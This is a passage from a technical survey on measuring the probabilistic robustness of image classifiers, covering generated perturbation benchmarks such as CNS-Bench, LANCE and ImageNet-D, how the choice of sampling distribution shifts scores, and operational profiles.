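In *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019) perturb images without using examples of a particular change. They use StyleGAN, a GAN in which some latent values control coarse features, such as pose, and others control fine ones, mainly the color scheme. They find latent values that reproduce a photograph, keep the coarse values, and replace the fine ones with those of a randomly generated image. Repeating the replacement with other random images gives a perturbation distribution.

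The label stays correct only if it doesn't depend on the fine features. This assumption is reasonable for a smile but poor for hair color. Wong and Kolter object that it is hard to know in advance what such a neighborhood will contain.

On CelebA face photographs, models detected smiles with 90.2% accuracy after ordinary training, 90.4% after training on random mixtures, and 92.3% after training on the worst mixtures. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the worst-case search finds difficult combinations that random mixing produces only by chance.

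Gowal and colleagues tested this explanation in a smaller experiment. They colored handwritten digits red, green or blue and varied the share of red digits in StyleGAN's training data. With random mixing, a linear classifier reached 88.6% accuracy when StyleGAN's training data was unbiased, 83.2% when 99% of the digits were red, and 53.6% when 99.9% were red. Training on the worst mixtures gave about 85% in all three cases, because the search could find green and blue even when they were rare.

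Skewed frequencies would also distort a probabilistic robustness score. Suppose a generator reproduces a collection of digits that is 99.9% red, and a classifier classifies only red digits correctly. It scores 0.999 under the generator's distribution but 0.333 when the three colors are equally common.

Models trained on pairs have the same problem. Wong and Kolter's CIFAR-10 data contains twelve corruptions in equal numbers, all at the highest severity, and their lighting data contains 25 lighting conditions per scene. Even a model that learned these frequencies perfectly would reflect how often the researchers included each condition, not how often a camera in use encounters fog, blur or dim light.

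## Neighborhoods made by diffusion models and text-guided edits

Learning a perturbation from examples requires a collection of images for each kind of change. A text-to-image diffusion model is trained on huge numbers of captioned images, so an evaluator can request fog or a sandstorm with a text prompt. The model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, guided by the prompt. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise, so an evaluator can keep the same noise while changing the prompt or the model.

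### Prompts, inversion and adapters

The simplest method is to change the prompt, for example from "a picture of a dog" to "a picture of a dog in snow". The change is then either present or absent. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen et al., 2025) shows that changing the prompt can also rearrange the whole scene, even when the seed stays the same. A classifier might then fail because of the new layout rather than the snow.

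Inversion starts from a real photograph and runs the diffusion steps backward to find noise from which the model reproduces it. The model then generates the image again from that noise with an edited caption. For some of the steps, it reuses the original's attention maps, which record how parts of the image relate to each other, to keep the rest of the scene in place. Reusing them for fewer steps allows larger changes, such as a new background.

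The third method adds a LoRA adapter, a compact set of changes to the model's weights, trained to move its images from "dog" toward "dog in heavy snow". If θ stands for the original weights, the new weights are

θ* = θ + s · θ_LoRA.

The number s is the adapter strength. At s = 0 the image has no added snow, and larger values usually add more, so s can be used as a continuous severity scale.

| Method | What the evaluator samples | What sets the strength | What should keep the label |
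|---|---|---|---|
| Changed prompt | Seed and description | Nothing | Class name in the prompt |
| Inversion and editing | Edit to the caption | Share of steps that reuse attention maps | Check that the edit leaves the class alone |
| Adapter | Seed and type of change | Adapter strength s | Class name in the prompt, adapter off in early steps |

None of these safeguards is reliable, so benchmarks also filter the images.

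### CNS-Bench: weather and style at continuous strength

Dünkel and colleagues built CNS-Bench with Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open text-to-image model, for 100 ImageNet classes. The benchmark covers 14 changes: eight styles, such as cartoon, painting and tattoo, and six outdoor conditions (snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm). They trained a separate adapter for each combination of class and change, 1,400 in total. Each adapter is active only in the last 75% of the denoising steps because the early steps largely determine the layout. With 50 seeds and six strengths from 0 to 2.5, this gave 420,000 images.

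Stable Diffusion's images differ from ImageNet's even without an added change. To reduce this difference, the team followed *Dataset Interfaces* (2023) and learned a new "word" for each class from ImageNet photographs. That paper describes ways to generate test images that show a requested change but keep the original object. With the learned words, ResNet-50's accuracy on unchanged generated images rose from 68% to 74%.

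Strong adapters can destroy the object in an image. To find out how often, Dünkel and colleagues generated 24,000 snow and cartoon images and removed the seeds whose images were already poor at strength 0. Automatic checks accepted the easy images, and two people judged each of the roughly 2,700 others. People also recorded whether the intended change was clearly visible in benchmark images.

| Adapter strength | Change clearly visible | Class no longer clear, before filtering |
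|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 24% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 49% | 8% |
| 2.0 | 76% | 16% |
| 2.5 | 84% | 29% |

The last column, calculated from the published counts, covers only snow and cartoon style. At the strengths where the change is usually visible, a substantial share of images no longer clearly show the class. Strength is also an imperfect severity scale, since raising it by 0.5 made the image fit the description of the change better, as measured by CLIP, in only 73% of cases.

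The final filter runs four tests on each image and rejects any image that fails at least two. Two tests use CLIP to compare the image with a text description. The other two use CLIP and DINOv2, a model trained without labels, to compare the image's features with those of the unchanged image. On the human-labeled set, the filter removed 88% of out-of-class images but also 12% of valid ones.

CNS-Bench includes a seed only if its images at all six strengths pass the filter, so every strength has the same seeds. This left 192,168 images, 46% of those generated. People then checked 300 random images and found three that did not show the class (1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 2.9%). The rate is probably higher at strength 2.5. If 29% of images are bad before filtering and the filter's error rates are the same at every strength, about 5% of the images that pass are bad. Requiring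 images at all six strengths to pass should reduce this somewhat.

### How the rankings change

Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers. The table gives average accuracy over all 14 changes for five of them.

| Classifier | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 1.5 | s = 2 | s = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network | 93% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 79% |
| DeiT3-B, a vision transformer | 91% | 90% | 88% | 84% | 79% |
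| ResNet-50 | 91% | 89% | 85% | 80% | 72% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 87% | 88% | 87% | 86% | 81% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 92% | 92% | 91% | 89% | 86% |

As strength increases, ConvNeXt-B goes from six points ahead of this CLIP model to two points behind. ConvNeXt-B therefore has the higher score if all six strengths are equally likely, about 0.89 against 0.86, but CLIP has the higher score if only the top two occur, about 0.84 against 0.82.

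The ranking also depends on the type of change. An older vision transformer does better than the other architectures when the painting style is applied at low strength but worse at high strength, while the order stays the same at every strength of the cartoon style. Dünkel and colleagues count two models as tied when their one-standard-error intervals overlap, so some reversals are larger than sampling noise alone would suggest.

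They also record each image's failure point, the lowest strength at which the classifier gets it wrong. If the classifier keeps failing at every higher strength, this point determines the image's probabilistic robustness score. For a strength drawn uniformly from 0 to 2.5, a failure point of 1.5 gives a score of 0.6.

Failures under snow accumulate gradually, but many under the cartoon style occur at about s = 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that classifiers may start to predict "comic book", which is itself an ImageNet class. That prediction counts as an error, although it is a fair description of some of these pictures.

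The filter may favor classifiers built from CLIP and DINOv2. Dünkel and colleagues avoided filters trained on ImageNet to reduce bias, but they filtered with CLIP and DINOv2 and also tested versions of both. The ten models with the smallest relative corruption error, which measures the loss of accuracy compared with AlexNet's, all come from these two families. They may well be more robust, since both families were trained on far larger collections than ImageNet. But the filter also removes images that CLIP and DINOv2 represent poorly, and classifiers built from them are likely to fail on those images.

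### LANCE: edited captions for real photographs

An earlier method, *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023), applies random edits to photographs instead of generating both versions. One model captions each photograph, and a language model changes one part of the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective, or the medium (for example, from photograph to sculpture). Stable Diffusion then inverts the photograph and regenerates it with the new caption.

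Text checks reject edits too close in meaning to the class name, since these could change the label. Image checks use CLIP to test whether the image changed in the same direction as the caption. The paper's formula for this test gives higher values to worse matches, but its algorithm keeps the images with high values, so one is probably a misprint. The checks don't use the tested classifier's predictions, so the method doesn't select images for being misclassified.

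The experiment covered 15 ImageNet classes in which classifiers often rely on the background. The table shows accuracy for the four models tested.

| Images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 79.9% | 85.4% | 85.4% | 56.3% |
| Reconstructions without edits | 79.9% | 85.4% | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| One random word replaced | 78.8% | 81.9% | 85.8% | 50.1% |
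| LANCE edits | 74.0% | 79.0% | 81.2% | 48.3% |

Reconstruction alone made almost no difference, so the loss came from the edits. ResNet-50 lost 1.0 points under random word replacement and 5.8 points under LANCE's edits, although the same image generator made both sets. Background changes affected the models' confidence most. In one example, ResNet-50 no longer recognized a dog sled after an edit changed the huskies to schnauzers.

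Fifteen people rated a sample of 50 edited images. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were 4.2 for realism, 3.7 for whether the edit succeeded and 4.5 for whether all the changes were relevant to the edit. Background edits had the lowest success rating, 3.3, partly because the model sometimes altered the wrong region. The original label remained plausible for 95% of images.

The other 5% matter because the drops in accuracy are so small. If ResNet-50 would have classified 80% of those images correctly but is now marked wrong on all of them, they alone lower its accuracy by 4 points, which is most of the measured 5.8. Prabhu and colleagues argue that such errors are too rare to affect their results much, but these numbers don't justify much confidence in that, especially with only 50 images in the human sample. The edited test set is also small. With the 781 images they inspected,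 each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 to 1.8 points.

Their examples of failed edits show how wrong labels arise. The class "space bar" requires a keyboard, so replacing a typewriter with a stapler removes the labeled object. Other edits changed more than they should have. Changing "woman" to "lifeguard" also changed the person's apparent gender and made the body more muscular, so a classifier's failure on that image can't be attributed to the word "lifeguard" alone.

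### ImageNet-D: images chosen because models fail

To build a difficult test, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) paired 113 object classes with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials in *ImageNet-D*. They used Stable Diffusion to generate images for every combination, with prompts such as "a backpack in the wheat field".

The full pool was easy to classify. A large CLIP model correctly classified 95.8% of the images with varied backgrounds, 94.0% of those with varied textures and 93.8% of those with varied materials, compared with 74.6% on ImageNet. The team therefore kept only images that this model and three other reference models all misclassified, which makes the CLIP model's accuracy on the benchmark 0% by construction. After human review, 4,835 images remained.

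The failures carry over to models that were not used in the selection. Of the 25 models tested, ResNet-101 scored 12.6% and another CLIP model 21.9%. The vision-language model LLaVA scored 49.7%, about chance level, when choosing between the true class and the wrong class CLIP ranked highest. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, LLaVA answered the same kind of question correctly 79.3% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also applied their selection rule to real ImageNet photographs. Accuracy fell to 11.1% for that second CLIP model and 41.4% for LLaVA, lower than on the generated images. Selection can therefore produce scores this low without generated images.

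This also weakens Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that ImageNet-C misrepresents robustness. They cite as evidence four training methods that improved ResNet-50's results on ImageNet-C but not on ImageNet-D. However, the comparison uses a small, selected part of the pool, and a ResNet-50 was one of the models used to select it. All five networks scored between 8.8% and 10.2% on that part, and their failure rates on the whole pool could be in a different order.

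Keeping only the images that a classifier appears to get wrong also raises the share with wrong labels. Suppose 1% of generated images show the wrong object, and the classifier's prediction differs from the label on 5% of all images, including every image with a wrong object. Then 20% of the apparent failures are the generator's mistakes, so human review matters much more here than for a random sample.

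Graduate students checked the images first. Crowd workers then answered whether they could recognize the labeled object in the image and whether the object shown could serve the same purpose. A yes to either question was enough to justify the label. Each task included an obvious match, an obvious mismatch and repeated images to catch careless answers. The 679 workers who passed these checks reached 91% agreement on a sample. Agreement doesn't measure how many labels are wrong, and the question about purpose is generous, since a strange object that someone could sit on may count as a chair.

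### What selection does to a failure probability

An invented example shows the size of these effects. A generator makes 1,000 images, of which 900 still show the intended class. The classifier misclassifies 90 of those 900, so its failure probability on valid images is 10%. It also assigns all 100 invalid images to a class other than the intended one.

An automatic filter with the error rates measured for CNS-Bench keeps 12 invalid images and 792 valid ones. The example assumes that the 108 valid images it discards are mostly unusual and include 42 of the classifier's 90 failures. In the last row, a reference model misclassifies 60 valid images, and the classifier also fails on 45 of them.

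| Images in the test | Number | Counted as failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generated images | 1,000 | 190 | 19.0% |
| Valid images, after a perfect check | 900 | 90 | 10.0% |
| Images that pass the automatic filter | 804 | 60 | 7.5% |
| Valid images the reference model gets wrong | 60 | 45 | 75.0% |

The classifier and the generator are the same in every row. Without the filter, the failure probability is overstated because invalid images count as errors. With the filter, the estimate is close to 10% but below it, because hard images are more likely to look invalid. To correct for this, the evaluator can have people label a random sample of the 196 discarded images and use it to estimate how many of them are valid and how many are real failures. This requires keeping the discarded images, or at least the numbers needed to regenerate them.

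The same effect appeared in the CNS-Bench data. A filter based only on CLIP removed 36% of valid images, and ResNet-50 then lost less accuracy than it did on the human-labeled set. With the four-part filter, the loss was close to that on the human-labeled set. CLIP is also not a neutral measure of generated images. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) reports that after filtering, generated images matched their text descriptions at least as well as real ones did, as measured by CLIP.

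CNS-Bench accuracy estimates the probability of a correct classification, but only for images that this generator makes and this filter accepts, with equal shares of the six strengths. LANCE could support a similar claim about random caption edits if the test were larger and had fewer wrong labels. The ImageNet-D scores show that many models share certain failures, but they don't measure how common those failures are. The 94% to 96% accuracy on the full pool is far more informative about that, even though nobody had checked all of the pool's labels.

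### Newer editors and generators

Image editors have improved a great deal since these benchmarks, but people still find many faults in their edits. *TECCI* (2026) asked people to judge five leading editors on whether they followed the instruction, left the rest of the image unchanged and produced a good-looking result. Nano Banana Pro did best, but no editor exceeded a 22% overall success rate. Color and appearance were the easiest to edit, and all five editors were better at following instructions than at leaving the rest of the image unchanged.

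The requests in this test were deliberately tricky, so the 22% success rate does not apply to ordinary edits such as adding snow. The result still matters because edits used to build a neighborhood need to avoid unintended changes. A rater built on Gemini matched the human verdicts 74.7% of the time, so automatic judging can only partly replace people.

*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes a check for this problem. After an editor such as FLUX.2 makes a change, such as replacing seagulls with pigeons, a program marks the region containing the birds. It then compares colors, edges and local structure before and after the edit, which passes only if the image changed enough inside the region and little outside it. This check works for replacing an object but not for adding fog or evening light, which should change the whole picture.

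*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* includes hand-picked images arranged in order of gradual change. It describes full control over such changes as a practical challenge because edits must keep the class and avoid artifacts. Hand-picked sequences can illustrate a change well, but they are not random samples, so a failure rate measured on them has no sampling distribution.

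A generator with switches for named concepts makes it possible to define an explicit distribution over perturbations. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) measures how likely a classifier's label is to change when perturbing images from such a generator. For its certificates, it flips each concept independently with probability ρ. With ten concepts and ρ = 0.1, an average of one concept changes per draw, and 35% of draws change none. Anyone can repeat this sampling or replace ρ with measured frequencies, but independent flips may combine concepts that rarely occur together.

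The perturbation distribution still depends on the choice of generator. *GenSyn10* (2026) provides 60,000 images in the ten CIFAR-10 classes, made by three recent generators using the same procedure, plus images from a fourth generator held back for testing. It is mainly meant to test whether detectors of AI-generated images still work on an unfamiliar generator. With the same design, an evaluator can compute a robustness score separately for each generator. A large difference between the scores would mean the result depends on how a particular model renders snow or fog.

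## How much the sampling distribution decides the score

As the rotated car example showed, a score depends on how often each angle occurs. The verdict at a given tolerance therefore depends on this too. Suppose the neighborhood allows rotations of up to 35 degrees either way, and a classifier recognizes a photograph at every angle up to 25 degrees but fails at every larger one.

| Distribution of the angle | Score | Passes at 5% tolerance |
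|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −35 to 35 degrees | 71.4% | no |
| Triangular density, highest at 0 and falling to zero at ±35 | 91.8% | no |
| Normal, standard deviation 10 degrees, cut off at ±35 | 98.8% | yes |
| Worst case (no distribution) | 0% | no |

The uniform score is 25/35. The triangular score is 1 − (10/35)², because the two ends of the triangle beyond 25 degrees hold 8.2% of its area. Under the normal distribution, the classifier fails only at angles more than 2.5 standard deviations from zero, which are rare.

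With a tolerance of 5%, the photograph fails under the first two distributions and passes under the third. An evaluator could therefore turn a failure into a pass by changing the distribution, without improving the classifier. The score can also be lower than the uniform score. It drops to 50% if someone mounts the camera crookedly, so that all angles between 15 and 35 degrees are equally likely.

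### Two bounds on the difference

Two bounds limit how much a score can change when the distribution changes. Let μ and ν be two distributions over the same parameters, and let C be the set of parameters for which the classifier is correct. The scores under μ and ν are the probabilities μ(C) and ν(C).

The total variation distance TV(μ, ν) is the largest difference between the probabilities that μ and ν give to any one set. Since C is one such set,

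|S_μ − S_ν| ≤ TV(μ, ν).

For the rotation example, the uniform and triangular densities cross at 17.5 degrees. The triangular distribution puts 75% of its probability inside that angle and the uniform puts 50%, so the distance between the distributions is 0.25. The two scores differ by 20.4 points, fairly close to the 25-point limit. A classifier that failed beyond 17.5 degrees would reach that limit.

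The other bound uses the ratio of the densities. Let F be the set of parameters for which the classifier fails. If the density of ν is nowhere more than R times the density of μ, then

1 − S_ν = ∫_F ν(t) dt ≤ R ∫_F μ(t) dt = R(1 − S_μ).

The failure probability can therefore grow by at most a factor of R. The triangular density is never more than twice the uniform density, so R is 2. The classifier fails at 28.6% of angles drawn uniformly, so it can fail at no more than 57.1% of angles drawn from the triangular distribution. The true figure is 8.2%, so the bound looks loose.

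The density ratio is much more useful than the total variation bound when failures are rare. If a classifier fails once in a million uniform draws, it fails at most twice in a million triangular draws. The total variation bound would still allow a failure probability of 25%.

However, the triangular density falls to zero at 35 degrees, so no finite multiple R of it bounds the uniform density. A test with triangular draws contains few angles near the edge and can miss failures there, which is a reason to sample from the wider distribution. An evaluator who records the angle of every draw can later estimate the score for a narrower distribution, without running the classifier again, by weighting each result by the ratio of the two densities.

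Both bounds weaken as the number of parameters grows. For independent noise on every pixel value, the density ratios multiply, so a ratio of up to 1.01 per value can grow to 1.01^3,072, or about 2 × 10^13, for a CIFAR-10 image. The total variation distance between two kinds of independent noise also approaches 1 as pixels are added. The bounds can be useful for a rotation or a brightness change, which has only one parameter.

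### "Uniform" depends on the parameter

A uniform distribution is neutral only for one way of describing the change, although evaluators often choose it because it seems neutral. For example, PRoA, the certification method that leaves its distribution unspecified, describes Gaussian blur by its variance, which ranges from 0 to 9. The width of the blur is the square root of the variance, so it ranges from 0 to 3 pixels, and a distribution that is uniform over the variance is not uniform over the width.

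Suppose blur width ranges from 0 to 3 pixels and a classifier fails when the width exceeds 2 pixels, which is the same as a variance above 4. If the evaluator samples the variance uniformly, the classifier fails with probability 5/9 and scores 44%. If the evaluator samples the width uniformly, it fails with probability 1/3 and scores 67%. Both evaluators can truthfully report "uniform blur over the full range".

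Fog can produce an even larger difference. A simulator might sample its thickness β uniformly between 0.01 and 0.1 per meter, which gives fog thicker than 0.05 per meter a probability of 56%. That probability is only 11% if the simulator instead samples the distance 1/β, at which an object keeps 37% of its own color, uniformly between 10 and 100 meters.

Using a fixed list of severities is also a choice of sampling distribution. ImageNet-C gives its five severities equal weight, but its designers decided where to place them. If they had put three of the five in the range where classifiers fail, instead of one, average accuracy would have been lower.

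### Measured differences in a norm ball

For PRBench, Zhang and colleagues compared the effects of uniform, Gaussian and Laplace pixel noise on trained networks, keeping the L-infinity radius the same. Before truncation at that radius, Laplace noise has a sharper peak and longer tails than Gaussian noise.

At a radius of 0.03, a standard ResNet-18 scored between 96.0% and 97.6% on CIFAR-10 under all three sampling distributions, so the choice hardly mattered. The table shows scores for the same architecture at a radius of 0.12.

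| Training (2025) | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.1% | 30.6% | 29.8% |
| With uniform noise | 70.5% | 49.3% | 48.1% |
| With Gaussian noise | 85.3% | 70.5% | 69.4% |
| Adversarial | 94.9% | 91.5% | 91.3% |

The sampling distribution changes the standard network's score by up to 17 points but doesn't change the ranking of the four networks. Training with Gaussian noise works better than training with uniform noise, even when the test noise is uniform.

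The cause may be the strength of the noise rather than its shape. If Gaussian noise has a standard deviation equal to the radius, and the program moves values beyond the radius back to the edge of the ball, the noise has about 55% more power (mean squared size) than uniform noise with the same radius. Reporting the radius alone is therefore not enough to show how strong the noise typically is.

Adversarial training reduced the difference in score between distributions to less than 4 points. This follows from the bounds, because when a classifier rarely fails anywhere in the neighborhood, there are few failures that a new distribution could weight more heavily.

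### The lowest score over a set of distributions

If nobody knows the right distribution, an evaluator can consider a whole set of them and report the lowest score. Wang and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, call this non-parametric probabilistic robustness. For a set M of distributions, it is

S_min(x) = inf { P[ h(x + t) = y ], t drawn from μ : μ in M },

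where inf is the greatest lower bound, which is the minimum whenever some distribution in M reaches it.

They prove that this value lies between worst-case robustness and the score for any single distribution in M:

worst case ≤ S_min ≤ S_μ.

The right-hand inequality holds because a minimum cannot exceed any member of the set. The left-hand one holds because the worst-case value never exceeds any S_μ. If M contains every distribution on the norm ball, S_min equals the worst case even when only one perturbation is harmful, because M includes the distribution that always produces that perturbation.

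Excluding such concentrated distributions doesn't help much, because if the classifier fails throughout some small region of the ball, a continuous distribution can still put almost all its probability there. The minimum is therefore informative only if M excludes distributions that concentrate on failures, and the evaluator has to decide which ones to exclude.

A second theorem covers the case where M allows a different distribution for each image. The average of the images' minimum scores is then no higher than the lowest average score under one shared distribution, because each image can get the noise that harms it most. Per-image distributions are appropriate for motion blur, while constant vibration should be modeled with a shared one.

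### Fitting a harmful distribution

Nobody can search all distributions over thousands of pixel values, so Wang and colleagues search only Gaussian mixtures. Sampling from a Gaussian mixture means picking one of K normal distributions at random and drawing from it.

1. A network extracts features from the image, and a small additional network turns them into the weights, means and covariances of the mixture.
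2. The program draws a short vector, with 128 or 256 numbers, from the mixture.
3. It enlarges the vector to the size of the image with bicubic interpolation, which makes neighboring pixels change together.
4. It limits every pixel change to the chosen radius with the function γ·tanh, where γ is the radius.
5. Training adjusts the mixture so that the classifier's output for the correct class falls relative to its highest other output.
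6. The evaluator then draws perturbations for test images and counts how many keep the correct label.

Training uses images that the classifier labels correctly, and the classifier stays fixed. The mixture may depend on the image, its true label, both or neither. Choosing one of the K normal distributions is a discrete step that gradients can't pass through, so training replaces it with a smooth blend of all K.

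The distribution that Wang and colleagues describe as learned from data is fitted using ordinary images, not recordings of noise. The fitting procedure looks for perturbations that make the classifier fail and does not measure what a sensor or camera does.

The mixtures were fitted only in L-infinity balls. The table shows CIFAR-10 results at a radius of 16/255 for mixtures of seven normal distributions that depend on both image and label. The scores are relative to each network's accuracy on unchanged images.

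| Network | Accuracy, unchanged images | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Learned distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 87.7% | 97.21% | 95.28% | 76.29% |
| ResNet50 | 90.8% | 94.94% | 92.42% | 86.84% |
| WideResNet50 | 91.1% | 96.25% | 94.20% | 81.32% |
| VGG16 | 92.3% | 93.36% | 89.08% | 74.53% |

ResNet18 has the highest score under uniform and Gaussian noise, and ResNet50 has the third highest. Under the learned distribution, they swap places, so an evaluator choosing between them by score would pick a different model depending on the sampling distribution.

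Part of this reversal comes from leaving out images that the network gets wrong without noise. Multiplying each score by the network's accuracy puts ResNet50 ahead of ResNet18 under uniform noise too, by 86.2% to 85.3%. But WideResNet50 still scores higher than ResNet50 under uniform noise (87.7% to 86.2%) and lower under the learned distribution (74.1% to 78.8%).

Networks that score the same under uniform noise can also score differently under their learned distributions. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, ResNet18 and ResNet50 both scored 95.2% under uniform noise, but under their learned distributions ResNet18 scored 53.2% and ResNet50 scored 64.5%.

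The effect depends on the radius, as in PRBench. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the learned distribution lowered the score relative to uniform noise by about 3 points at radius 4/255, 8 points at 8/255 and 21 points at 16/255.

### Whether the learned score is conservative

Wang and colleagues want to know how robust a classifier is "at least" when the distribution is unknown. Each distribution their method learns gives an upper bound on that minimum, because the search covers only part of the set of possible distributions, and a minimum over part of a set can't be lower than the minimum over the whole set. The classifier could therefore do worse under a distribution that the search missed. They acknowledge this in an appendix, although they present the method as a conservative estimator, meaning one that errs toward a low score.

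They also bound the gap, using the total variation distance between the worst-approximated distribution in the full set and its nearest mixture. If the full set includes a distribution that always produces the same perturbation, this distance is 1 for any mixture with some spread. The bound is then 100 percentage points, the largest gap possible.

Their own experiments show that the gap can be large. The next table gives scores for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, again with a mixture of seven normal distributions. In the last column, the mixture acts directly on the pixels instead of on a short vector that is then enlarged.

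| What the distribution depends on | With enlargement | Directly on pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.25% | 52.73% |
| The label | 64.88% | 36.92% |
| The image | 84.17% | 69.00% |
| Image and label | 76.27% | 51.76% |

The lowest value, 36.92%, is less than half the 76.29% in the main results for the same network and radius. Wang and colleagues had good practical reasons to leave the direct method out of their main experiments, since training was unstable and the method hardly works for larger images. But the true minimum over all distributions in this ball is at most about 37%.

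The order of the rows is also wrong. A distribution that depends on the image can always ignore it, so its minimum can't be higher than the minimum for a distribution that depends on nothing. But the estimate is 84.17% for the image-dependent distribution and 73.25% for the independent one, so the search for image-dependent distributions ended well above the minimum. Letting the distribution depend on the image as well as the label also raised the estimate, when it should have lowered it or left it unchanged. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that stronger dependence consistently gives lower scores.

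Longer training lowers the estimate further. On a small subset of CIFAR-10, a mixture of three normal distributions gave a score of 0.39 after 100 passes over the data, 0.31 after 300 and 0.25 after 500, and the score was still dropping when training ended. The main experiments used 50 passes, but the subset is too small to show how far their scores would fall with longer training.

The choice of feature network also affects the score. ResNet50 scored 86.81% when the mixture used its own features but 80.12% with ResNet18's, so the higher score can't be ResNet50's minimum. ResNet50 leads ResNet18 by about 10.5 points when each classifier is scored with its own features, but by 3.9 points when both use ResNet18's features and 0.4 points when both use ResNet50's. ResNet50 stays ahead with all four feature networks tested, so the ranking is better supported than the size of the lead.

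An ordinary image defect can be more harmful than the learned noise. Under the mildest motion blur, ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 73.65% of its accuracy on clean images, lower than its score of 76.29% under the learned noise. On Tiny ImageNet the figures were 33.78% and 53.20%. The comparison covered 21 networks, including adversarially trained ones, and motion blur gave the lower value for 16 of them. Blur can change a pixel by more than 16/255, which takes the image outside the norm ball, so these results don't violate the theorem. A low score inside the ball is therefore not a lower limit for changes outside it.

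Wang and colleagues suggest that the components of a mixture could represent fog, motion blur or low-light noise. That would be a good use of the method, but it would require evidence about how these conditions vary and a neighborhood that includes them. In their experiments, the components don't correspond to any such conditions.

If only the radius limits the set of distributions, a better search only pushes the score toward the worst case, where AutoAttack already brings ResNet18's accuracy to 0.00%. The score of 76.29% therefore reflects the limits of one mixture model and 50 passes of training. It is useful evidence that uniform noise can hide large differences between networks, but it doesn't measure how often the classifier will fail or its highest possible failure rate under realistic noise.

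### Measuring an operational profile

An evaluator who knows where the classifier will be used can measure the sampling distribution instead of guessing it. The result is an operational profile, an estimate of how often each kind of input or condition occurs in use. The idea comes from software engineering, where testers use it to focus on what users do most.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, applied it to classifiers. If Op(x) is the density of inputs in use, the probability of misclassifying the next input is

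λ = ∫ 1[ h(x) is wrong ] Op(x) dx,

where the bracket equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. They divide the inputs into small cells, each with a single true label, and rewrite the integral as

λ = Σ Op_i λ_i.

Here Op_i is the probability that an input falls in cell i, and λ_i is the probability of failure for inputs in that cell. Each λ_i is 1 minus a probabilistic robustness score, where the cell is the neighborhood and the profile inside the cell is the perturbation distribution. A complete profile therefore determines both the weight of each cell and the distribution of inputs within it.

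Neither quantity is known exactly. If the estimates of Op_i and λ_i are independent, with variances V[Op_i] and V[λ_i], cell i adds

λ_i² V[Op_i] + Op_i² V[λ_i] + V[Op_i] V[λ_i]

to the variance of the total, where Op_i and λ_i stand for the estimated values. Running the classifier more often reduces V[λ_i] but not V[Op_i]. For that, the evaluator needs more observations of the conditions in use.

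In the rotation example, suppose a camera's operator records its tilt in 2,000 independent situations and finds 40 angles between 25 and 35 degrees and none above 35. The classifier that fails past 25 degrees then has an estimated score of 98.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 97.4% to 98.6%, so it passes at 5% tolerance.

The interval holds only if those 2,000 observations are independent, and successive video frames are not. If a camera recording at 20 frames per second leans for a minute, it produces 1,200 frames at nearly the same angle. The operator would need to record many separate periods of use, preferably in different places and seasons.

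The method is easiest to use when the profile covers only a few conditions. Zhao and colleagues demonstrate their method on points in a square, which they divide into 62,500 cells. Dividing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image into just two ranges would produce more than 10^900 cells. A profile over tilt and fog thickness could use a few hundred cells and still describe changes that matter.

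They estimate how common each cell is by placing a small bump of probability around each point in the existing dataset and averaging the bumps. This assumes that the dataset is a random sample of the inputs the classifier will receive. They warn that training sets are often balanced on purpose, with similar numbers of each class even when some classes are rare in use.

Some cells also contain no data and so have no label. Zhao and colleagues label these cells by running the classifier on random points in each one and taking a majority vote. If the classifier is wrong throughout an empty cell, the vote produces the wrong label and the cell appears perfectly safe. This error is most likely in rare conditions, where the data are sparsest.

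Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* that testers who work without an operational profile may spend their effort on failures that are unrealistic or very rare in use. They propose searching for failures that are relatively likely to occur.

Few evaluators have followed this approach, and only one entry in Zhao's list of estimators uses an operational profile. Zhao argues that the distributions of clean images and perturbations should both reflect the profile, and that the system's specification should determine the size of the allowed changes. He adds that this has to be worked out case by case. A profile measured on one road in summer gives little information about another road in winter, and the score needs revision when conditions change.

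### Assuming less than a full profile

When measurements are scarce, the lowest score over a set of distributions can still be useful if the evaluator states plainly which distributions are plausible. In the rotation example, the evaluator can calculate that score exactly under each of several assumptions.

| Assumption about the angle, which never exceeds 35 degrees | Lowest possible score |
|---|---|
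| None | 0% |
| The density is at most twice the uniform density | 42.9% |
| Larger tilts are never more likely than smaller ones in the same direction | 71.4% |
| The same, and at least 90% of tilts are within 15 degrees | 95.0% |

The second row follows from the density ratio. The failing angles make up 28.6% of the range, and their probability can at most double.

The result in the third row holds because any density that never rises as the angle moves away from zero is a mixture of uniform distributions, each running from zero to some angle a. The classifier scores at least 25/35 on each of these, so it can't score lower on any mixture of them. An evaluator can apply this to any classifier by averaging its results from zero to each possible a, in both directions, and taking the lowest average. This is far easier than fitting a Gaussian mixture, and the result is a lower limit apart from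 sampling error.

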